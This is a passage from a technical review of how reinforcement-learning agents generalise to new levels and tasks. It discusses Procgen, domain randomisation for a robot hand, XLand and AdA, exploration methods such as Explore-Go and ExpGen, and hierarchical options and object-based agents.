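| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe's team found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels, and some was still noticeable at 16,000. Earlier studies of transfer had used far fewer levels. The number needed depends on the network and the game. At 4,000 levels, the gap between training and test performance was about 12 points for the three-layer network and about 2 for the deeper one. In a maze game from the same paper, where the agent sees only the squares around it, the deeper network with an added memory still had a gap of 12 points at 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at 128,000.

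Even the agents trained on 100 levels solved two thirds of the new levels, so they had not simply stored 100 separate solutions, although they had plenty of opportunity to do so. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them, each exactly once. The same number of episodes spread over 100 levels would be about 20,000 attempts at each.

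The agents' scores on new levels depended on more than the number of training levels. With 500 training levels, adding randomness to the agents' actions improved these scores more than standard methods against overfitting did. The scores do not show how the agents recognise coins and obstacles, which other researchers have studied by examining features inside CoinRun networks.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

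They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent moved on to the next whenever it succeeded. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. An agent that has to master one level before it sees the next can extend a memorised routine one level at a time.

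In Procgen, making a network two or four times as wide improved its scores on new levels, and a three-layer network almost completely failed to learn. These results count against one argument for variety, that limited storage pushes agents towards rules. If it did, small networks should generalise best.

In the other result, Rainbow, the successor to DQN, at first struggled to learn anything useful. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the varied levels made its updates erratic. When they ran eight copies in parallel and averaged the updates, performance improved greatly. This is consistent with averaging preserving what the updates share and cancelling the rest, although averaging also reduces noise from other sources.

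### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In many Procgen games, the training score rose once the number of training levels passed a certain point. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit.

The 2019 paper has the clearest figures, from a harder version of CoinRun in which the agent has to collect several coins scattered over platforms. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, the training score dropped to 10.4, while the score on new levels rose to 8.9. Both scores then rose with more training levels, reaching about 15.2 with 409,600 levels and 15.9 with an unlimited number.

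Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some levels are much easier than others, and a skill learned on an easy level, such as jumping over a monster, helps the agent earn rewards on harder ones. A memorised route helps only on the level where it was learned. With more levels, agents are more likely to learn skills that transfer between training levels, which raises the training score too.

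If this view is right, training on many levels for a limited time makes the training signal less ambiguous, because general skills then earn more reward than memorised routes even on the training levels.

However, the agents had not finished learning. They trained for 2 billion steps, whereas with unlimited levels the score took about 6 billion steps to settle at around 20. The rise therefore shows that more levels led to faster progress, but not what agents with few levels would eventually have achieved.

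Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tested a curriculum in which the difficulty of generated levels, on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained only on the hardest levels never won one, while agents trained with the curriculum won 57% of new levels at the highest difficulty. In two of the other three games, agents trained with the curriculum never reached the hard levels, and training at the highest difficulty gave better results.

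### What the generator leaves out

The Frogs agents that won 57% of hard generated levels won no games on the five human-designed levels. Each generator could produce roughly $10^8$ different levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty, so a shortage of possible levels does not explain the failure.

To see what was missing, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game and compared them with the human-designed ones. One of the human-designed Frogs levels had a river in the row where the player starts, a feature the generator never produced. The other four resembled only a small group of the generated levels. The researchers were not sure why the agents also failed on those four.

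In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets, the generated levels looked more like the human-designed ones. Agents trained on the hardest generated levels scored 32 out of a possible 52 on new generated levels, and between 22 and 44 on the human-designed levels, where the maximum score ranged from 32 to 70.

In Zelda, the player takes a key to a door while avoiding enemies. An agent trained on one human-designed level scored 7.0 out of 8 on that level and at most 0.5 on any other, often less than random play. Agents trained on four human-designed levels averaged 1.9 on the fifth. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of generated levels scored at most 1.0 on that fifth level, although they did much better than the four-level agents on new generated levels. This comparison uses a single test level, but it shows that four relevant levels can help more than an unlimited supply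 of less relevant ones.

The storage argument also needs correcting, because the rule that takes less storage than memorised actions only has to cover the levels the generator produces. If no generated level starts in a river, a rule that doesn't cover that case is simpler and earns just as much reward.

### Domain randomisation and the robot hand

Training a real robot is slow and wears out the hardware, so researchers train policies in simulation. Because no simulation matches the real machine exactly, they use domain randomisation, varying the simulator's details from episode to episode in the hope that the real robot will fall within the range of variations the policy can handle.

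Akkaya's team at OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. They varied friction, gravity, the size of the cube, delays between commands and movements, and sensor errors. For the separate network that located the cube in camera images, they varied lighting, camera angles and surfaces.

They set the ranges with an algorithm called automatic domain randomisation. It starts with a single simulated hand. It then repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and measures the policy's performance. If the average performance exceeds an upper threshold, the range widens, and if it falls below a lower threshold, the range narrows. The overall amount of variation is the average logarithm of the widths of the $d$ ranges:

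$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\big(\phi_i^{\text{high}} - \phi_i^{\text{low}}\big)$$

The researchers compared policies on the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions. The table gives the average number of targets reached in a row, up to 50, over 500 simulated and 10 real trials. Higher values of $H$ mean wider ranges.

| Policy | $H$ | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
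| Ranges set by hand | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Success on the real hand rises steadily with variation, but the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power. The "large" policy and the one with manually set ranges can be compared fairly because they trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the "large" policy reached five times as many targets on the real hand.

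For the Rubik's cube, standard software calculated which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to carry out the turns. A full trial required a total of 43 face turns and flips of the whole cube. The best policy, using a cube with sensors that reported its face angles, averaged 26.8 and completed the sequence in two of ten trials. A policy with ranges set by hand averaged 1.8.

The policy also adapted to the particular hand and cube it was using. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged around 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down again. A small network that read this memory could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although training hadn't required the policy to record the cube's size. These results support their hypothesis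 that variety encourages adaptation, but don't establish that the policy adapted because its capacity was limited.

### XLand and AdA

The robot hand always had the same task, but Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied the task in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Their environment, XLand, is a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, coloured floors and movable objects. Each task consists of a landscape, a goal for each player and the other players' policies. Goals are made up of relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", combined using "and", "or" and "not". For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal as input at every step.

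The researchers kept 1,678 combinations of landscapes and games out of training and paired each with seven sets of policies for the other players. They also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Without further training, the final agent earned some reward in 95% of the generated test tasks, including every one that people could solve. This standard is easy to meet, because satisfying the goal for a single moment counts. On the hand-written tasks, the agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 of 900 steps, at least 65% of what an optimal player could achieve.

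Variety alone was not enough to produce this agent, since reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not succeed. Stooke and colleagues had to keep changing the mix so that the agent trained on tasks neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. They also trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous generation, and gave the network a component for processing goals. The test tasks used the same controls, physics and kinds of objects as the training tasks, so the results show generalisation to new scenarios within one very large environment.

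In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules for combining objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The game can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to experiment. The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier ones, while its weights stay fixed.

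The extended world allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The main single-player agent drew its training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. Every attempt lasted at least 75 steps, so the agent's 100 billion training steps can have covered at most about 5% of the pool, and memorising whole tasks would have been of little use.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, who had to cope with lag. In one of these tasks, AdA tried different combinations of objects in its early attempts, found one that worked and then repeated it more efficiently.

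The team also compared this pool with a smaller one of 200 million tasks. Agents of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the larger pool, and the difference was greater for the larger network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* interprets this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. The smaller pool contained only 4,000 landscapes and 50,000 games, each of which appeared in many tasks, so the agents may have overfitted to the landscapes and games rather than to whole tasks.

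Like XLand's first agents, AdA needed more than varied tasks. Choosing tasks at the limit of its current ability worked far better than choosing them at random. AdA's attention-based memory also adapted much better than a plain recurrent network, an older design that carries a running summary of past steps.

AdA's failures also reflected the limits of the generator. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

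### The view in 2026

Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) write in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* that varied levels prevent an agent from memorising particular trajectories and force it to learn policies that work on all levels of a task. "Prevent" is too strong for a fixed set of levels, given how well agents memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards. The paper's experiments address the related question of whether recordings of earlier attempts can help an agent learn. In two Procgen games, recordings from a wide range of levels were more useful than recordings of better play.

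In 2026, researchers still relied on this idea but made narrower claims for it. Singh and Kanjilal used variety to make a robot model less dependent on object positions. Seth and colleagues found that a wider range of tasks in Banyan produced systematic transfer but made it harder for agents to keep learning.

Developers of language-model agents have extended the idea from varied levels to varied environments. The evidence from games is only a rough guide to whether this works, because CoinRun's levels all share the same controls and physics, as do XLand's tasks. Xi and colleagues found negative transfer from BabyAI to WebShop, but their model had trained on only one environment, so that result doesn't settle the question either.

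## The view that the states an agent has visited matter more than the number of scenarios

An agent that trains on 200 levels experiences only a small part of each one. As its policy improves, it spends most of its time on the routes that earn reward and gets little practice elsewhere. In a new scenario, or after a single mistake, it can end up far from those routes. Some researchers therefore attribute poor generalisation more to the narrow range of states the agent visited than to a shortage of scenarios. Others add that an agent in unfamiliar states acts as if it were certain when it should be trying alternatives. If they are right, agents could generalise better without more training scenarios.

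### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested agents without changing the environment. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots, which have to keep moving without falling over. In the test, one agent controlled the robot at first, and another, trained separately, took over partway through the run. The researchers used only high-scoring runs that the original agent had been able to continue, so a good policy could have carried on from every handover.

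The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a fall for PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that rewards agents for varying their actions. In the "relay" columns, agents took over from others trained with the same algorithm.

| Robot | SAC, own runs | SAC, relay | PPO, own runs | PPO, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 | 38.0 | 3.9 | 81.6 |
| Walker | 0.8 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
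| Hopper | 0.4 | 32.6 | 0.9 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Each humanoid agent ran in its own posture, so different agents visited states that hardly overlapped. An agent that took over from another had to correct a posture it had never been in. The ant has four legs and is hard to topple, which is probably why unfamiliar states did it little harm.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised actions for a limited number of states. Like the lookup agent in the key-and-door room, they respond to what they observe. The SAC agents' networks also contained some information about the danger. On the humanoid, their estimates of future reward averaged 590 in their own states. In states reached by other SAC agents, the estimates averaged 305 where the agent that took over went on to succeed and 103 where it fell.

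To broaden training, the researchers sometimes started a training run from a state the agent had reached earlier in its own training, choosing the one with the lowest of these estimates out of five candidates. With the same number of training steps, the humanoid's failure rate fell from 38.0% to 5.8%, and its ordinary performance did not suffer. Choosing the old states at random lowered the rate only to 19.7%. Starting from the narrow set of states visited by one other trained agent raised it to 55.7%, while using the broader set from eight such agents lowered it to 11.4%.

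### How an agent creates its own misleading clues

Narrow experience also affects which features of the environment an agent learns to use. In the key-and-door room, an agent that always takes the same route never stands at the door without the key, so it can learn to toggle the door on arrival without checking for the key. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek named this problem policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). An agent that follows certain trajectories picks up correlations that hold only on those trajectories. According to *Breaking Habits* (2025), earlier work on imitation learning had studied similar correlations, but only ones the agent had not helped to create.

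Visiting more states should break such correlations. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of visiting more states in a five-by-five grid. During training, the agent always started in one corner, four steps from the goal. In the test, it started in a different corner, eight steps from the goal. The agent stored its value estimates in a table, so it could not apply what it had learned about one square to another.

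One version of the agent explored by taking a random action with a fixed probability. The other added a bonus to the estimated value of each action:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how many times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus makes rarely tried actions more attractive. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the version with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the version without it did worse and its results varied widely between runs.

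Jiang and colleagues also built a neural-network agent that explores where several value estimates disagree, and it matched or beat the best earlier methods on Procgen. They present exploration as one way among others to improve generalisation.

### Explore-Go

The grid experiment is an easy case because the agent could visit the new starting square during training. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) call such a state reachable and ask whether exploration also helps when the agent could not have reached any of the test states.

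Their example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal at its centre. In each of the four training scenarios, the background is a different colour and the agent starts at the end of a different arm. On the shortest routes, the agent sees only four states, and the colour alone is enough to choose the right move in each. If the agent visits all four arms in every scenario, it sees 16 states, and each colour appears equally often with every correct move. The colour then no longer indicates the right move, so the agent has to use its position. In the experiment, ordinary PPO solved the training scenarios but did not reliably succeed when the background was white, while an agent that explored did much better.

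Explore-Go, the method that produced this second agent, changes only how training episodes begin:

1. Draw a number $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$.
2. Explore for $k$ steps, ignoring the task's reward.
3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode, and let the agent attempt the task from there.
4. Train the agent only on what happens after the exploration.

The agent does not explore in this way at test time. The name reverses that of Go-Explore, which returns to an earlier state and then explores.

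Training only on the later steps matters because exploration can produce wrong value estimates. DQN updates its estimate for an action $a$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ the action the policy prefers there, and $\gamma$ a number just below one that discounts later rewards. An exploring agent often does something other than $a'$ in $s'$. It then never finds out what $a'$ leads to, so the target contains a guess. With Explore-Go, the agent follows its own policy from the new starting state and can correct the guess.

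The main test used Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others whose doorways matched none of the training layouts. Explore-Go improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO over 20 runs, even though it lowered PPO's training performance. Its exploration steps counted towards the training budget, so agents using Explore-Go learned from less data than the agents they were compared with. Explore-Go also improved test performance in a first-person maze and in two simulated control tasks.

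Another DQN agent kept exploring throughout training and learned from those steps. It tried a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go but generalised worse, and its value estimates were less accurate. This suggests that visiting more states is not enough unless the agent also learns what to do in them. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of visiting more states from the effect of learning what to do in them, and most of the tasks involved reaching a particular place or position.

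### Why a fully visible task becomes partly hidden

Wider exploration during training does not stop an agent from being overconfident. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must choose its label from ten options. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. Before training, they filled its memory with the outcome of every label for every picture, so it had nothing left to explore.

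On the training pictures, the best policy gives the correct label at once, so what the agent would do after a mistake never matters. After a wrong guess on a new picture, DQN sees the same image again, so it repeats the wrong answer.

Suppose that, given its training, an agent should assign an 80% chance to "t-shirt", 15% to "coat" and 5% to "shirt". If it repeats its best guess, it loses nothing when it is right and 20 points when it is wrong:

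$$0.80 \times 0 + 0.20 \times 20 = 4 \ \text{points on average}$$

If it instead works through the labels from the most to the least likely, it loses

$$0.80 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.25 \ \text{points}$$

An agent without memory cannot keep track of its guesses, but it can vary them at random. Its best policy is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right, which loses about 1.3 points here. Better image recognition makes the problem rarer, but an agent that recognises 95% of new pictures still loses one point on average by repeating wrong guesses. It would lose at most 0.45 by eliminating labels, even if it always tried the correct one last.

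In the experiment, DQN did worse on new pictures than both a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and an agent that eliminated labels, although all three did equally well on the training pictures. The researchers programmed the two alternatives by hand, so the result shows which behaviour generalises but not how an agent could learn it.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the agent's situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot see everything that determines what happens next. Nothing is hidden in the guessing game itself, because each picture has one correct label. But many ways of labelling new pictures fit the training data, and the agent cannot tell which of them is true. Let $D$ stand for the training data, $\mathcal{M}$ for one complete environment that fits them, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$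 for the probability that $\mathcal{M}$ is the true one. A test episode then works as if someone had drawn an environment at random and not told the agent which one it was:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid D)}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected return of policy $\pi$ at test time, and $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in environment $\mathcal{M}$. An agent that knew the environment could act optimally without memory or randomness, but it generally needs one or the other to maximise the average. The equation holds only if the probabilities are right, which includes giving some weight to the true environment.

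Training can even favour the policy that generalises worse. For example, a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo could read a map, or it could look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better there.

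In a shorter article with the same title, Ghosh (2021) applies the argument to mazes. An agent that wrongly tries to walk through a wall stays in the same place with the same view, so if its policy is fixed and has no memory, it tries again. A single error can therefore make it fail the whole episode, even if its policy is right almost everywhere else.

### Using disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

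Nobody can compute $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$ for a video game, so Ghosh's team approximate it with several policies. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies, each on its own random selection of the training levels. A penalty discourages each policy from straying too far from the combined policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

If all four policies give a high probability to going left, the combined policy goes left. If each gives a high probability to a different direction, the combined policy chooses each direction about a quarter of the time, so the agent does not stay stuck at the same wall.

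The team tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. It clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. When trained on only 50 Maze levels, PPO got worse on new mazes as training went on and ended up scoring below an untrained policy, which did not happen to LEEP.

Random moves are a slow way to escape from a dead end, however. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replace them with a policy trained to explore. This policy ignores the game's own reward and receives one for reaching observations that differ from those earlier in the episode:

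$$r_I(s_t) = \log \big\lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \big\rVert$$

Here $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is one of the most similar earlier observations, so the agent earns little by staying where it is.

Policies trained to explore generalised to new levels much better than policies trained on the game's reward. After training on 200 Maze levels, the generalisation gap was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for the reward-trained one. In Jumper, the gaps were 8.5% and 27.5%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the game's reward favours one route per level, which an agent can memorise, while exploration is more varied. A method such as following the left-hand wall works in many mazes.

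The ExpGen algorithm combines this policy with ten others that seek the game's reward. At each step of a test episode, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten agree on it. Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a few steps, which may bring it to a place where enough of them agree again. The number of steps is random because otherwise the agent could bounce back and forth between two squares.

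The table shows scores on new levels after training on 200 levels. IDAAC, the strongest earlier method, trains a network to ignore irrelevant details of the screen. ExpGen can use IDAAC in place of PPO.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
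| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 39.8 |

A score of 8.3 in Maze means that the agent solved 83% of new mazes. The gains are large in Maze and Heist, where the agent has to find its way, and small or absent in many other games. LEEP scored only 5.3 on the training levels of StarPilot, so its low score on new levels there is not a failure to generalise. LEEP divides among four policies the training steps that PPO uses for one, which may have left each with too few.

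ExpGen does better in new mazes because it stops following its reward-seeking policies when they choose different actions, and explores instead. The policies themselves were trained in the ordinary way and may be just as overfitted as an ordinary agent's. Exploring also makes ExpGen risky for a real robot, where a wrong move could do damage.

Gathering information can also help an agent memorise. Zisselman's team hid the walls and the goal from a Maze agent with memory and trained it on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them but did no better than random play in new ones. Such an agent can work out which maze it is in by bumping into walls and then recall the solution.

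### What exploration can and cannot replace

ExpGen and Explore-Go both improved agents while keeping the training set fixed at 200 scenarios. The argument from variety does not explain this, because it only predicts that agents improve as the number of scenarios grows. The number of scenarios an agent needs therefore depends on what it does in them and on how it acts when it is unsure. A gap between training levels and new levels remained, however. In Heist, ExpGen with PPO scored 9.4 on its training levels and 7.4 on new ones.

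For Explore-Go, the disagreement is partly about what counts as a scenario. Under the formal definition, a different starting state is enough for a new context, and Weltevrede's team describe their method as artificially increasing the number of contexts. The agent creates these contexts by moving around in the levels it already has, so nobody has to design new levels.

This also limits what exploration can teach. An agent that explores the single key-and-door room can visit every square with and without the key, but it never finds a second key or a wall in a different place. In the cross-shaped grid, exploration taught the agent to ignore colour only because the four training scenarios had different colours. With one blue scenario, the agent could have visited every arm without seeing the colour change. Wider experience can teach an agent which differences between its scenarios are unimportant,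 but not about a rule or an object that is missing from all of them.

Exploring at test time only partly solves this problem. Elimination works in the guessing game because the correct answer is always one of ten known labels, the penalty for a wrong guess is small, and the agent finds out that the guess was wrong. An agent facing a door that needs two keys might find the second key by chance, but its training would not have taught it what the key was for. DeepMind's AdA learned to experiment with unfamiliar rules, but it had trained on a vast range of tasks with different rules.

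## The view that structure must come from the design of the agent

Teaching an agent structure through varied scenarios can take a lot of training, as the thousands of levels in Procgen and the billions of tasks in AdA's training pool suggest. Researchers who emphasise the design of the agent attribute much of this need for training to how agents represent their situation. An agent whose policy refers to squares has to learn how to fetch a key separately for every square where the key might be, whereas one whose policy refers to keys has to learn this only once. On this view, what an agent can represent determines what it can transfer, and extra scenarios mostly make up for a poor representation.

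### Actions that last for several steps

Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds in structure by letting an agent choose among whole routines as well as single moves. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such a routine an option and gave it three parts:

$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi$ chooses the moves while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. For example, an "open-the-door" option can start only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. An option can be closed-loop, meaning that its policy responds to each observation, whereas a macro-action is a fixed list of moves.

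Three options would be enough for the key-and-door room:

| Option | May start | Policy | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | While a key lies on the floor | Walk to the nearest key and pick it up | When the agent has the key |
| Open door | While the door is locked | Walk to the door and toggle it | When the door is open, or after ten steps |
| Go to goal | Anywhere | Walk towards the goal | At the goal, or after ten steps |

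Five possible moves at each step give about 9.8 million sequences of ten moves, and only two of them solve the room. An agent that chooses options at random has three available at the start, two after it has the key and one after the door is open. It therefore makes every choice correctly one time in six, and a wrong choice wastes at most ten steps.

The same three choices still work if the key or the door moves, as long as each option's policy can find the object in its new place. An option whose policy is a lookup table would fail just as the lookup agent did. Options therefore make it easier to find the right order of subgoals, but they don't explain how an agent learns to reach each subgoal in a new room.

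They can also help when the order changes. Suppose the door needs two keys and the agent can carry both. It then has to find the order "fetch key, fetch key, open door, go to goal". Random choices produce this order without a mistake one time in 18.

Options also speed up learning from reward. If option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps, collects a discounted reward $r$ and stops in $s'$, the agent can update its value estimate as follows:

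$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A single update carries information about the reward back over $k$ steps instead of one. Sutton and colleagues showed a similar effect in planning, using a grid of four rooms and options that lead to the doorways. Accurate values spread from the goal by one square per round of calculation with single moves, and by one room per round with the options. When the goal was in a doorway, two rounds with the options were enough to find the best route from every square.

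An agent can also reuse what it knows about its options. In *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022), agents learned when each option works and what it changes. They represented this knowledge in terms of their own view or the objects around them, so most of it still applied in a new level. In a maze game with keys, levers and locked doors, the more levels the agent had experienced, the fewer samples it needed to model a new one. The researchers gave it the options in advance.

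### Which options to learn

A person can see that the key and the door matter in the grid room, but researchers have not found a reliable way for agents to discover such options themselves. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) says it is still unclear what counts as good structure. Some methods identify bottlenecks such as doorways, while others learn options directly from the reward. All of them use computing time and sometimes extra experience, which is worthwhile only if the agent uses the options it finds enough.

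Adding more options can also make learning harder. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, studied deterministic tasks that give a reward only at the goal. They estimate the difficulty of learning from experience as

$$J = |A| \cdot \mathbb{E}[d(s)]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions, including options, and $d(s)$ is the length of the shortest solution from state $s$. In the key-and-door room, five moves and a ten-step solution give a difficulty of 50. With the three options added, the agent has eight actions and a three-step solution, so the difficulty falls to 24. If a designer also added 17 useless options, it would rise to 75, which is worse than having no options at all.

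Li and colleagues found that options help less when the solutions to a task share fewer patterns. They also proved that macro-actions make learning harder in some environments. Options helped more with finding the reward than with learning from experience already gathered. Most of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, including superhuman scores in all the Atari games, did not use options.

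### Subgoals that form inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for options in networks that had learned to predict behaviour. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured places in a set order, some in a grid world and others controlling a simulated four-legged robot. They then trained networks to predict the experts' next action and, as a secondary task, the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the current subgoal.

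A simple linear classifier could nevertheless read the current subgoal from the grid-world network's internal activity, and it became more accurate as the expert took more steps. To find out whether they could use this activity to steer the networks, the researchers trained a small adjustment for each subgoal $g$ at the middle layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

Here $e$ is the network's activity and $U^{(g)}$ is a matrix of learned weights. When the researchers switched on the adjustments in the right order, the networks completed sequences of subgoals that were longer than any in their training and in new orders.

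This test still relied on labels for the subgoals. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the adjustments without labels. It stores a code $z_t$ for the current adjustment and updates it with

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is a proposed new code. When $\beta_t$ is near 0, the old adjustment continues, and when it is near 1, a new one takes over. After training, the switches coincided almost perfectly with the moments when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. Each adjustment therefore works like an option, with its own behaviour and a learned stopping point.

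The researchers then set new tasks that rewarded the agent only for completing a whole sequence of subgoals. Standard reinforcement learning failed because the original network succeeded in only about one in a million random attempts. It reproduced action sequences from its training data but did not try new combinations of subgoals. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to choose the metacontroller's codes, the agent reached a high success rate within a million episodes.

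These results show that a network can form subgoals without receiving them as labels. However, the structure was already present in the data, because Kobayashi and colleagues had built the tasks from those subgoals and the experts were pursuing them. Turning the subgoals into useful options also took careful design. When the researchers trained both networks together, instead of training the first and then freezing it, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. The experiments therefore support the view that structure can be learned from data, but they also show that the agent's design affects whether reinforcement learning can use that structure.

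### Agents built around objects

Comparing agents with different designs on the same varied scenarios tests the design view more directly. Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) did this in *Structured agents for physical construction*, where agents stack blocks in a simulated two-dimensional world. In one task they must fill in target shapes, and in another they must connect three targets to the floor while avoiding obstacles. A program generated the scenes, and all agents trained until their performance stopped improving.

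Some agents received an image or a list of objects, compressed it into a single vector and chose coordinates for the next block. The most structured agents represented the scene as a graph with a node for each object. Each link between a spare block and a block in the scene stood for actions such as "place block D on top of block B", and the network estimated the value of each action. What such an agent learns about stacking two blocks applies anywhere in the scene, whereas an agent that chooses coordinates has to relearn it for every location.

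The training scenes had one to eight target shapes. With 16 targets, the most structured agents covered nearly twice as many as they had seen in training, while the other agents' performance levelled off or fell sharply. In the other task, the three targets were always at the same height during training. When the researchers put them at different heights, the structured agents did only slightly worse, but the others' scores dropped to nearly zero.

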